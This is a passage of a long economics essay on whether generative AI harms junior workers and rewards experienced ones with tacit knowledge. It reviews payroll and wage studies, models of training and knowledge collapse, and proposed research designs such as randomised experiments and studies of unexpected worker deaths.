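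In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the payroll study. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and defined high exposure by how much people used Claude for an occupation's tasks. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down wages.

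The phrase "decline in wage growth" is confusing. Apollo puts the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary, so the figure seems to be a shortfall in pay rather than a slightly lower growth rate. A change in the mix of workers can't easily explain the shortfall, since hiring fewer low-paid beginners would raise average pay.

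The studies disagree less about jobs than they appear to, because Edlich and Slok pool all ages, and in the payroll data exposed occupations as a whole also kept growing. They do disagree about pay, but there are reasons to doubt Apollo's estimate. The 24.3 per cent loss it finds among service workers is far too large to blame on chatbots after about two years without strong evidence. Its sharp cut-off for "high exposure" also makes the result depend on which occupations fall just above it. Azar and colleagues did more to compare similar jobs and found a smaller fall in wages. Apollo found no significant loss for the highest earners, who tend to be experienced, but no gain either.

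### Interest rates, over-hiring and slow hiring

All of this assumes that AI caused the gap between young and old workers, but there are several other possible causes. One is higher interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked that March and April and then fell sharply. ChatGPT came out more than six months after the peak, so AI can't have started the decline.

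In a February note, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accepted that interest rates affect overall employment but argued that they explain the gap poorly. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for this sensitivity changes the estimate for young workers from −17.9 to −17.8 points. This check is limited because the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly captures goods-producing industries. It may miss software companies that could hire freely only while interest rates were low. A stronger argument is that the gap kept widening for years after rates peaked.

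Past over-hiring is harder to dismiss. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below where it started. A simple correction would only have undone the pandemic boom. But *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, a critique of the payroll study, cites an acknowledgment in an earlier version of that study that adjusting for firms does not rule out over-hiring of exposed workers within them.

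Over-hiring is unlikely to explain most of the recent fall. If, for instance, firms needed few 23-year-olds in 2024 because they still employed the many they had hired in 2021, the 26-to-30 group in exposed jobs should have grown as those recruits aged. The table of age groups shows no such increase. Tucker's 2026 study of government records found a similar pattern by age and industry, but also found that some of the divergence began before generative AI.

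Slow hiring matters more to who gains. Slok argued in June, according to Fortune (2026), that beginners are struggling because firms are neither hiring nor firing much. Suppose a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and it recruits 25 new 22-year-olds. If it cuts recruitment to 20 a year, after four years it has 80 employees in this age group. The number in their forties hasn't changed, because people who were in their thirties have replaced those who turned 50.

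A general slowdown can hit the young hard and leave the experienced untouched, even if firms value experience the same as before. But it explains the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs only if it hits the exposed jobs harder. It might, because exposed jobs more often need a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap is similar in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

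That answers the claim that AI has nothing to do with it, but does not show that firms value experience more. If AI reduced the need for workers of every age equally, and firms responded only by hiring less, the payroll records would look much the same for the first few years. Experienced workers would keep their jobs because firms dislike dismissing people. The losses would then probably spread gradually to older age groups. The −4.8 estimate for people aged 26 to 30 could be the start of this, but it is too imprecise to tell.

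Remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring, since beginners are harder to supervise and train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of what looked like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and got the opposite result. By 2025, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of new hires, and of 1.5 points after controlling for remote work. These conflicting results from two large datasets are a good reason not to be confident in either.

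Of the alternative explanations, education weakens the result most, and controlling for it halves the estimate for the youngest workers. If AI replaces the codified knowledge that graduates bring, this control also removes part of AI's effect. But if the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the right one.

Results from other countries make purely American causes less likely. In Sweden, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 5.5 per cent among people aged 22 to 25 after ChatGPT's release and rose by 1.3 per cent among those over 50, according to HR Reporter's *GenAI favours senior staff at expense of new talent*. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that in Germany, employment fell among career starters in exposed occupations while overall employment remained stable. But interest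 rates rose and remote work spread in Europe over the same period too. Within the United States, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states that use Claude most. AI explains this pattern more easily than interest rates do, though those states may also have the most technology firms.

### Age is not a measure of tacit knowledge

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the payroll data would not show that tacit knowledge protected anyone. The data are grouped by age, so the supplier's 29-year-old account manager falls in the second-youngest group despite his six years with the customer. Older workers also differ from younger ones in many other ways that could protect them, such as being more likely to be managers and more expensive to dismiss.

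Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to measure knowledge more directly. They had a small OpenAI model read 7,514 job titles with their descriptions and rate from 1 to 10 how much each job relies on codified knowledge, and then how much it relies on tacit knowledge. They then averaged the ratings by occupation. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. After allowing for education, the link for experienced workers remains, but the link for young workers does not. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they write that the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge "appears important".

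This comparison is the only evidence here based on an attempt to measure tacit knowledge, and on its face it supports the hypothesis. It shows that experienced workers' jobs grew faster in occupations rated high in tacit knowledge. But it leaves out AI, so it doesn't show whether the same was true in those of the occupations that AI affects. The model was instructed to class construction, machine repair and cooking as tacit, along with management and negotiation. If a housing shortage raised demand for builders in their forties, their job growth would add to the apparent reward for tacit knowledge.

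The scores are also assigned by job, so every account manager gets the same score, whether she is on her first day or has ten years of experience. Researchers could use them to detect a reward for working in an occupation learned by practice, but not a reward for knowing one's own firm.

The payroll study hints that experience protects some workers less than others. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment in exposed jobs fell behind for everyone up to the age of 30, whereas in the full sample the losses are concentrated among workers under 26. If knowing how an office works were enough to protect a worker, a clerk with eight years in the same office should be at least as safe as a graduate who started last year.

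Studies of senior posts get closer to what a person does, but they have a similar difficulty. Firms in Chandar and Klein Teeselink's study may have promoted the extra seniors from within or recruited them from outside. An outsider with twenty years in the industry brings judgement and contacts but doesn't know, for example, which of the firm's price lists is current. If most of the new seniors came from outside, firms were paying for general experience, and the employees who knew the business best may have gained nothing.

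## How future workers will acquire tacit knowledge

The supplier's 29-year-old account manager learned the December rule on the job. He probably spent his first year filling in order forms and chasing signatures, and found one December that nobody would sign. Junior jobs combine simple work with this kind of learning, and firms have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. If AI fills in the forms, the next account manager will have to learn some other way, and somebody will have to pay for it.

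### Paying for training with simple work

Trainees usually pay for their training by doing routine work for less than it is worth. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That money covers her salary and lets the firm recover the cost of training her before a rival hires her away. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that made general training worth providing.

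Learning tacit knowledge depends heavily on being near experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, by Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, cites a study of engineers at a Fortune 500 company. The company's offices closed and later reopened, so researchers could compare engineers who sat with their colleagues to those who did not. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced ones, and they later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to hire them away, which suggests that much of what they learned was useful outside the firm.

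### Why firms automate too much junior work

A trainee without savings might offer to pay for her training later, out of her higher earnings. Ide explains why this rarely works for tacit knowledge. Nobody can specify what the expert has to teach, so no court could check whether the expert taught it. And if the trainee stops paying, a lender can't seize her knowledge as it could seize a house. So she can pay only with her work, and her wage can't fall below zero.

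In his model, experts need a fixed number of routine tasks done, by either novices or machines. A novice who works with an expert reaches that expert's level of skill and becomes an expert in the next generation. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but the most they can offer is to work for free.

Suppose a leading lawyer would make $20,000 more by using a machine than by hiring a trainee, but training with her would raise the trainee's lifetime earnings by $50,000. The trainee would be willing to give up $20,000 of those earnings for the job but can't, so the lawyer buys the machine, and together they are $30,000 worse off than if the lawyer had hired the trainee. Ide shows that sufficiently skilled experts automate even when novices work for nothing, so lower starting pay would not save these traineeships.

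The displaced novices still find jobs in the model, but with less skilled experts. They learn less and have less to pass on when their turn comes to teach. Training can therefore get worse while the number of junior jobs stays the same. In the June 2026 version of the paper,

growth per generation = (novices per expert)^θ − 1

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide illustrates this with a θ of 0.5 and 1.7 novices per expert, which gives growth of 30 per cent a generation. If machines that are twice as productive take over work equal to half a novice, growth falls to 10 per cent. Output jumps by 68 per cent at once, but after three generations it is no higher than it would have been without the machines, and after four it is 16 per cent lower.

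The September 2025 version puts rough numbers on this for the United States. The fall in annual growth, in percentage points, is

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is normal growth of 2 per cent a year, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, which Ide sets at 65 per cent. People spend T years as novices and another T as experts, with T set at 20, and θ is again 0.5. Ide took the one-time gains in the table from other economists' forecasts.

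| | Cautious case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level tasks automated | 5% | 30% |
| One-time gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Fall in annual growth | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Time until the gain is used up | under 15 years | about 20 years |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | −2.7% | −14% |

Ide presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to innovation, and Ide assumes that firms use AI only to replace novices. The figures also depend heavily on how much growth comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If it were half as much as Ide assumes, the loss in the aggressive case would be 0.08 points instead of 0.35.

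Automation can also increase training if it saves experts enough time to take on more projects. Suppose an expert runs two projects with four novices each. If AI halves the number of novices per project but lets her run five projects, she trains ten people instead of eight. In the model, this requires machines that are much better than novices, and training does not increase if supervising the remaining novices still takes most of her time. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing, such as fetching coffee, does not reduce their learning.

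Ide thinks displacement has been stronger so far. But the studies of junior employment don't follow people to their next employer, so they don't test whether novices end up with worse teachers. Older evidence suggests that a first job has lasting effects. Economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions, and years later they were less productive researchers.

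His model is about skills that workers can take to another employer. By Becker's reasoning, a firm has more reason to pay for staff to learn about its own customers and systems. General judgement is therefore more at risk than tacit business knowledge. But junior staff often learn both in the same job, so a firm that abolishes the job loses both.

### When training still pays

Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) starts from another weakness in the bargain: a trainee can leave as soon as she has learned enough. Seniors therefore pass on what they know gradually. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes two ways AI changes this arrangement. A trainee is useful only once she can do more than AI can do alone, and a fully trained person produces more with AI's help.

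Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than e times the floor, where e is about 2.72. A simplified version of the bargain shows where this number comes from. Suppose a trainee earns nothing until her training ends, but could leave at any time and earn what she currently produces. A fully trained lawyer produces X a year and the interest rate is r. To keep the trainee from leaving, the firm has to limit what she knows, so that with t years of training left she produces no more than

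X × e^(−rt)

If training lasts T years, the firm's total gain, valued at the start, is T × X × e^(−rT). The gain is largest when T is 1/r, and the trainee then starts at X/e, or 37 per cent of full output.

With X at $200,000 and r at 20 per cent, training lasts five years and starts at an output of about $74,000. An AI system that can do $60,000 worth of work on its own changes nothing, because the trainee starts above that level. If AI can do $100,000 worth, the firm has to bring the trainee up to that level at once, which leaves only three and a half years of training and reduces the firm's total gain by 6 per cent. If AI can do $150,000 worth, less than a year and a half of training remains and the gain is 41 per cent smaller than without AI. But if AI also raises a trained lawyer's output to $450,000, the ratio of that output to what AI can do alone is 3 again, and training is worth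 more to the firm than it was before AI.

If the ratio falls below e, training is therefore no longer guaranteed, but it may still continue. Kellogg Insight suggests that a firm can estimate the ratio by comparing the output of its best-trained people using AI with the output of AI alone. The later version of *Training in the Age of AI* replaces the output of AI alone with the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

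By this measure, training for the account manager's job looks fairly safe as long as AI lacks the facts about her customer, because an AI system that schedules the signature for December produces very little on its own. If the firm records her calls and lets AI read them, AI can produce more on its own, and the training looks less safe.

Rayo mentions other ways of paying for training, such as trainees agreeing to work for lower pay after they qualify, and government grants and loans. Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. None of these methods is cheap, and tacit knowledge is hard to certify because nobody can write it down.

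### How general knowledge could collapse

People can also stop learning while they keep their jobs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Working on a particular case produces some of each. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug can fix her own system and may post the explanation online, where it helps many strangers. She does the work to fix her system, and the benefit to strangers has almost no effect on how hard she tries.

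AI that gives good advice on the particular case makes this effort less worthwhile. People put in less of it and still make better decisions for the time being, but they add less to what everyone knows. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so it needs constant renewal. In the model,

next year's knowledge = 1 / (change + 1/(this year's knowledge + new findings))

The formula measures knowledge by its precision, or how close people's estimates are to the truth. "Change" is the uncertainty that a year's events add. If knowledge and new findings are both 1 and change is 0.5, knowledge stays at 1. If AI permanently halves new findings, knowledge falls to about 0.78 and stays there.

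Knowledge collapses completely only if people keep reducing their effort as general knowledge declines. They do so in the model because the details of a case are worth nothing to someone who doesn't understand the basics. The size of the reduction depends on the elasticity of effort. If the return to effort falls by 10 per cent, effort falls by 10 per cent with an elasticity of 1 and by 41 per cent with an elasticity of 5.

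General knowledge can collapse in a self-reinforcing way only if the elasticity is above 4. In that case, if the accuracy of AI advice is below a certain threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts with too little eventually loses it all. Above the threshold, every community loses it all. If the elasticity is below 4, this kind of collapse doesn't happen, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off. Communities that pool their findings better can withstand more accurate AI.

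In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, AI knows the particular case and people supply the general understanding. This is nearly the opposite of the sales-plan example, where the supplier's AI knows about pricing and contracts but not about the customer. The context in the model also changes completely every period, so nobody can build up six years of knowledge about a customer. Their warning therefore applies most directly to a firm whose AI has already read all the records and listened to all the calls.

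### Grandmothers and other objections

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure the elasticity on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who keep learning because of licensing, liability and their reputations. This is a strong objection, since an elasticity of 4 is a high threshold for any profession with compulsory training. Unlicensed office work, such as account management, may reach it more easily.

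They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did when it predicted protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, in which AI-generated data keep general knowledge above zero. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their research, general knowledge still declines unless AI adds a great deal to it. AI's discoveries therefore weaken the prediction of total collapse more than the prediction of some decline.

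In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. This decline fits the model. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats. They would then still be learning, but other people could no longer read what they found out.

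Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model belongs to a single generation and learns only for private benefit, but real communities also have older people who teach. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped younger relatives survive and passed on what they knew. They benefit when their dependants do well, so AI advice gives them no reason to stop teaching. In the formula, they add a constant amount to the new findings. If they contribute 0.1 a year, knowledge settles at 0.4 even if everybody else stops learning.

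This rules out total collapse as long as such teachers exist. But in Ide's model, today's novices are the next generation's teachers. If fewer of them learn the work well now, the contribution of 0.1 will shrink when they are old enough to teach.

The model implies that the remedy is a temporary ban on AI advice for particular cases, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of that advice. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible because no developer wants to make its own product worse. They prefer better ways of pooling what people find out, such as open repositories and professional bodies. In the model, better pooling helps whatever the elasticity.

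### Do people learn when they work with AI?

All of these models make assumptions about how people learn, and the evidence on that is mixed. The most encouraging result comes from the customer-support company, where, when the AI assistant broke down, workers apparently kept some of what they had learned from it.

An essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, which Kallel and El Louadi describe, suggests the opposite. Some participants wrote with a language model and others without, while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who used the model had weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most could not quote from their own essays afterwards. When they later had to write unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the model. The study was small and short, and neuroscientists disagree about whether lower connectivity means impairment. The failure to quote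 is stronger evidence, though people may make little effort to remember an essay they wrote for an experiment.

Support workers could edit or reject each AI suggestion, and they saw within minutes whether it had solved the customer's problem. Essay writers could accept a paragraph without ever finding out whether it was good. If this difference explains the results, a junior employee who drafts sales plans with AI will learn more by also seeing how customers respond to them.

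Trainees learn less by watching an expert than by doing the work themselves. Ide cites research by Matthew Beane which found that the practical skills of junior staff declined after hospitals adopted surgical robots and financial firms adopted automated tools. Such tools let a senior person do more alone, which leaves less for the trainee to do. Language models are a different technology, but an account manager who can use AI to produce a whole plan in an afternoon has a similar reason not to involve anyone else.

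In the Argentine experiment on education, the test without AI covered only the problem participants had just worked on, so it didn't show whether they could solve a new one. Testing tacit knowledge requires a harder task, such as handling an unfamiliar customer after several years of working with AI.

### Faster learning and harder work

AI could also speed up learning. Ide suggests that it might show novices a wide range of examples and guide them whenever they ask. A support worker who meets a technical problem once every five months could practise it ten times in an afternoon with a simulated customer, and the company has enough records to make the simulation realistic. But a supplier that has negotiated with its largest customer only a dozen times has little to base a simulation on, so it might mostly teach a junior to expect behaviour that the real customer doesn't show.

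Juniors may also get harder work sooner. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created new work for junior analysts, such as standardising data and checking complex formulas. Rayo describes a hopeful future in which trainees start with advanced tasks and end up more productive than any previous generation. In his model, this depends on the ceiling rising faster than the floor.

Garicano calls the level of skill at which a person can direct AI and notice its mistakes the "supervision threshold". People below it compete with AI. AI can help them learn faster, but this helps them reach the threshold sooner only if their learning speeds up by more than the threshold rises. If AI doubles the speed at which a graduate learns, but progress in AI triples the amount she needs to know, she takes 50 per cent longer to reach the threshold.

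Rayo would like universities to close this gap by teaching broad principles that help graduates judge AI's work. That could raise the value of a degree, but the return to schooling in exposed occupations seems to have been falling, so universities would probably have to change what they teach. They also can't teach the December rule, which a junior can learn only by being in the room with the customer. AI could make this easier by taking over the formatting that used to keep her at her desk, but the firm would have to pay her to attend meetings where she contributes nothing at first.

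AI can also advise people who missed out on learning when they were young. In the 2025 version of his model, Ide finds that such advice recovers part of the loss from automating junior work. But novices who expect to have good advice later have less reason to learn the work themselves.

### What this does to the pay of today's experts

If fewer people acquire tacit knowledge, those who already have it should become scarcer, but only slowly. Suppose 100 people enter a profession each year, and each stays for 30 years and counts as experienced after ten. The profession then has 2,000 experienced workers. If recruitment falls to 80 a year, that number doesn't change for ten years. It is 1,900 after 15 years and 1,600 after 30. A 55-year-old will probably retire before the shortage matters, whereas a 35-year-old could benefit from it for the second half of her career. A shortage of this kind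 can hardly explain any pay gains that experienced workers have made since 2022.

In Ide's model, experts gain sooner for a different reason. Automation makes them more productive right away, while the losses fall on later generations. Experts' skills also stay competitive for longer, because each new generation improves on them by less. Senior staff do less well in Garicano and Rayo's model. Part of their income comes from trainees who work for low wages in return for knowledge, and when the ratio falls below e, senior staff have less knowledge left to sell.

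A shortage of experts will raise their pay only if firms still need what they know. By then, AI may have learned their methods from recordings, or it may advise less skilled people well enough that they can replace the experts. In the knowledge-collapse model, even knowledge that remains scarce can lose its value. For example, an account manager's understanding of her customer is worth little if nobody at the firm understands the business well enough to act on it.

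Knowledge of a single firm can become scarce much faster, because only one person may have it. If the supplier stops hiring juniors, the account manager has no potential successor, which strengthens her position when she asks for a raise and gives her a reason not to train anyone. In the earlier bargaining example, she and the firm produced 100 together and she earned 50. If she trains a colleague who could produce 50 without her, her pay falls to 25. The firm gains more than the 25 she loses, because it could still produce 50 if she left. It can afford to pay her for the training if it makes the offer before she leaves.

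## Which studies could identify the winners and losers

To test whether workers with tacit knowledge gain from AI, researchers usually score how much of that knowledge an occupation needs or count workers' years of experience. Neither method separates knowledge of one firm from skill that several firms would pay for.

### Scores for whole occupations

In the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an AI model to rate job titles for codified and tacit knowledge. They first gave the model a list of O*NET categories sorted into the two kinds, with law, accounting and medicine as codified and negotiation, customer service and counselling as tacit. The ratings capture a broad difference between book learning and practice, but they may understate the tacit part of the learned professions. The list puts treating injuries under codified knowledge, for example, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues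 describe a surgeon who learns to tell when tissue tension is wrong.

The payroll study's main text instead describes the scores as based largely on the education, work experience and on-the-job training that occupations require. Such scores would measure entry requirements, which employers sometimes raise just to get fewer applicants.

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) included tacit knowledge as one of the index's four parts. The index builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as board games, are often easier to automate than tasks they find easy, such as handling objects. Three AI models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on each part from 0 (hardest to automate) to 2 (easiest), so tasks that need the most tacit knowledge score 0 on that part. Typing data from paper forms scores 2, while inspecting a venue for an event scores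 0 because customers leave some requirements unstated and venues try to hide their faults.

The venue inspector's knowledge resembles the account manager's. But Schaal told the models to judge whether entry-level or senior staff usually do the task. By that rule, a task needs tacit knowledge if juniors don't usually do it, so using the score to explain why AI hurts juniors more than seniors would be circular. Schaal also finds that better-paid occupations need more tacit knowledge, which is unsurprising because the score partly measures seniority. The overall index is even less suitable for this purpose because it averages the four parts. A task with 0 for tacit knowledge and 2 for everything else gets 1.5 out of 2, and so looks highly exposed.

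In *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets*, Valdes-Bobes (2025) compared how occupations' education and experience requirements relate to automation and augmentation by AI. Valdes-Bobes measured tacit knowledge by combining the work experience and on-the-job training that an occupation requires, and measured AI use from records of how people used Microsoft's Copilot. Occupations that require more education had more automation and more augmentation. Those that require more experience had more automation and less augmentation, the opposite of what Valdes-Bobes had predicted.

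This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that AI complements tacit knowledge, because "augmentation" here means how often people use AI for an activity. Electricians, for example, need a lot of practical experience. A low score shows that people seldom use Copilot for activities like theirs, but AI could still make electricians more valuable.

The estimates are also less certain than they look. The data have 107,901 rows, one for each combination of occupation, industry and area, but the AI and knowledge measures vary only between 738 occupations. Each occupation therefore appears about 146 times with the same values of these measures. If the repeated rows add no information, the true standard errors are about √146, or 12, times the published ones. The estimate for experience and automation is then less than 2 standard errors from zero instead of 22, and the one for augmentation is 1.4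 instead of 17, so neither is clearly different from zero. The results for education would still be clearly different from zero after this correction.

Researchers inside a firm could measure one person's knowledge more directly. They might ask the account manager 20 questions about her customer, such as who has to approve a discount, and check which ones an AI system can answer from the firm's records. If she answers 18 correctly and the AI gets 11 of those 18, she knows seven unrecorded facts. The researchers would have to keep her answers from the firm, because otherwise the test would give it a record of what she knows. To detect knowledge she can't put into words, they could compare her results at work with those of a newcomer who had read all her answers.

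### Years in the occupation and years in the firm

Length of service is easier to measure than knowledge, but researchers have to separate experience in the occupation from tenure, meaning time with the current employer. The supplier's 52-year-old recruit, for example, has long experience but almost no tenure. Levy Yeyati and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they calculated experience as age minus years of schooling minus six, which also counts years out of work.

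With data on both, researchers could estimate

ln(pay) = other factors + b × experience + c × tenure + AI × (d × experience + e × tenure)

where experience means years in the occupation, and AI is 1 if the worker's firm uses it and 0 if not. If AI makes general skill more valuable, d should be positive. If it makes firm-specific knowledge more valuable and workers get part of the gain, e should be positive. Leaving out tenure would mix the two effects, because people with long tenure usually have long experience too.

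Research that Levy Yeyati and colleagues review suggests that both kinds of knowledge matter. Huckman and Pisano found that some of a heart surgeon's skill is specific to her hospital and doesn't move with her. Kambourov and Manovskii found that years in the occupation account for most of the value of experience. The average return to tenure may therefore be small, which would make a change in it hard to detect. If another year with the firm raises pay by 0.5 per cent and AI increases that return by a fifth, the return rises by 0.1 percentage points, about the size of the standard error on Levy Yeyati and colleagues' early-career estimate.

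Tenure is an imperfect measure of firm-specific knowledge, even with good data. People stay longer in jobs that suit them, so pay can rise with tenure even if nobody learns anything. Some of what people learn in a firm is also useful elsewhere. Arellano-Bover and Saltiel found that when workers leave a firm, they keep the pay gains from what they learned there. To find out how much of a worker's knowledge is specific to her firm, researchers need to track her pay when she changes employer.

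### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the predictions that follow from the logic of four explanations for recent trends. Several of the explanations may be true at once.

| Explanation | Pay by tenure | Pay after changing employer | Senior hiring | Junior hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI complements firm-specific knowledge | Rises faster with tenure among people with equal experience | Movers lose more than they used to | Firms keep and promote their own staff, with little extra hiring from outside | May fall, but firms still need successors |
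| AI complements general skill | Rises faster with experience, not with tenure | Experienced movers keep their gains or add to them | More hiring from outside | May fall |
| AI only replaces juniors | Little change among experienced staff | Little change for experienced movers | Little change | Falls where AI does junior tasks |
| Causes other than AI | Changes equally at similar firms with and without AI | Same | Same | Same |

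The best data are on junior hiring, but it can decline under all four explanations, so it does little to distinguish them. Workers' pay after they change employers is more useful, because a rival will pay for general skill but not for knowledge of the old firm. Researchers also need to measure output, because pay will not reflect the value of a worker's knowledge if the firm keeps the whole gain from it.

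### Four research designs

Four study designs could provide better evidence. One builds on work by the economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, who used unexpected deaths of German workers to study how easily firms can replace people. The parts marked as suggestions follow from the theory, not from a published proposal.

| Design | Data needed | Who holds them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that varies access to AI and to a knowledgeable colleague | Value of each person's work | The firm that takes part | Suggestion. Researchers have randomised AI access alone |
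| Unexpected departures before and after AI adoption | Everyone's pay, tenure and occupation, deaths, and each firm's adoption date | National statistics and employment agencies, plus surveys of AI use | Jäger and Heining used deaths. The comparison by AI adoption is a suggestion |
| Staggered introduction of an internal knowledge tool | Date each team got the tool, and each worker's output, pay and tenure | Employers and their software suppliers | Used in the customer-support study. Testing knowledge of particular customers is a suggestion |
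| Payroll records linked to AI usage logs | Pay, tenure, changes of employer, and what people use AI for | Payroll companies, AI companies and employers | Danish researchers have linked pay to surveys of AI use. Linking it to logs is a suggestion |

### An experiment with AI and a colleague

The supplier could ask new employees to write renewal plans for customers they have never met. It would decide at random who can use AI and who can question the customer's account manager for half an hour. The average value of a plan, in thousands of dollars, might be:

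| | Without the colleague | With the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 16 |
| With AI | 14 | 26 |

AI adds 4 when the newcomer works alone and 10 when he can also ask the account manager. The difference is the interaction:

26 − 14 − 16 + 10 = 6

A positive interaction means that AI and the colleague are complements. Here, her help is worth 6 without AI and 12 with it. If a plan made with both AI and the colleague were worth only 18, the interaction would be −2 and the two would be substitutes.

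Whether AI and the colleague are complements or substitutes can depend on whether researchers measure in dollars or percentages. AI alone raises the value of a plan from 10 to 14, or 40 per cent, and the colleague alone raises it to 16, or 60 per cent. Both together would give 20 if the dollar gains added, and 10 × 1.4 × 1.6 = 22.4 if the percentage gains multiplied. A result of 26 is above both figures, so it shows complements on either scale. A result of 22 would show complements in dollars but slight substitutes in percentages. The dollar measure is the relevant one for how much the firm could afford to pay the colleague.

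This experiment can't show whether the account manager helps because she knows the customer or because she is good at planning. To find out, other newcomers could consult an equally experienced account manager who has never met the customer. If their plans are worth 15 without AI and 22 with it, the interaction is 22 − 14 − 15 + 10 = 3, so half of the original 6 comes from general skill and half from knowing the customer. Another group could use AI and written notes of the account manager's answers, without speaking to her. If their plans are worth 25, the notes preserve nearly all of her contribution, and the firm won't need her help again until the facts change.

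Measuring an interaction takes many plans. If the value of plans has a standard deviation of 8, 100 plans in each group give the interaction a standard error of 2 × 8/√100 = 1.6, which is small enough to detect an effect of 6. The part due to knowing the customer is only 3 and has the same standard error, so the researchers would want at least 200 plans in each group. Few suppliers renew that many large contracts in a year. Expert judges could rate the plans instead, but a judge who doesn't know the December rule would give full marks to a plan that breaks it.

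The main threat to this design is that knowledge may leak between groups. A newcomer who learns the December rule may mention it to someone in another group, and an AI system that remembers past sessions may include it in answers to everyone. The account manager's help would then appear to be worth less than it is. Running each version of the experiment in a different office, with separate AI accounts, would prevent most leakage but require many offices.

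### When an experienced worker dies

Jäger and Heining used workers' deaths to study how firms cope with losing someone for good. A short experiment can't show this, and resignations are a poor guide because people often leave when a firm is already in trouble. They found that the pay of the remaining workers rose on average, which suggests that firms couldn't easily replace the person from outside.

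To study AI, researchers could compare what happens after the death of a long-serving worker before and after a firm adopts it, and subtract the change at similar firms without AI. For example, the loss of such a worker might cut a team's sales by 6 per cent before adoption and by 10 per cent afterwards, while at the other firms the figure goes from 6 to 7 per cent. The extra loss associated with AI is

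(10 − 6) − (7 − 6) = 3 percentage points

A positive result suggests that the worker had become more important to the firm, while a negative one suggests that AI had captured some of her knowledge or helped her colleagues manage without it. Repeating the comparison for equally experienced workers who had only recently joined the firm would show how much of the difference comes from knowing the firm.

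Changes in workers' pay after a colleague dies would give more direct evidence of who gains. If two account managers know the same customer and one dies, the firm depends more on the other. If AI has made knowledge of that customer more valuable, the surviving manager should get a larger raise than she would have before AI.

The main problem with studying unexpected deaths is the small number of cases. If one experienced worker in 1,000 dies unexpectedly each year, records of 100,000 such workers at firms with AI provide about 100 cases a year. Firms also don't adopt AI at random. A firm that depends heavily on three people may adopt AI because it fears losing one of them, which would make AI appear to increase the harm a death does to a firm.

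### Opening a firm's records to AI, team by team

An AI tool that searches old emails, contracts and call transcripts gives a firm part of its workers' knowledge while they still work there. Large firms often introduce such tools gradually, so researchers can compare teams that have one with teams still waiting. The workers in the customer-support study had no customers of their own. A supplier could run the same kind of test with account managers, who do, and choose at random which teams get the tool first.

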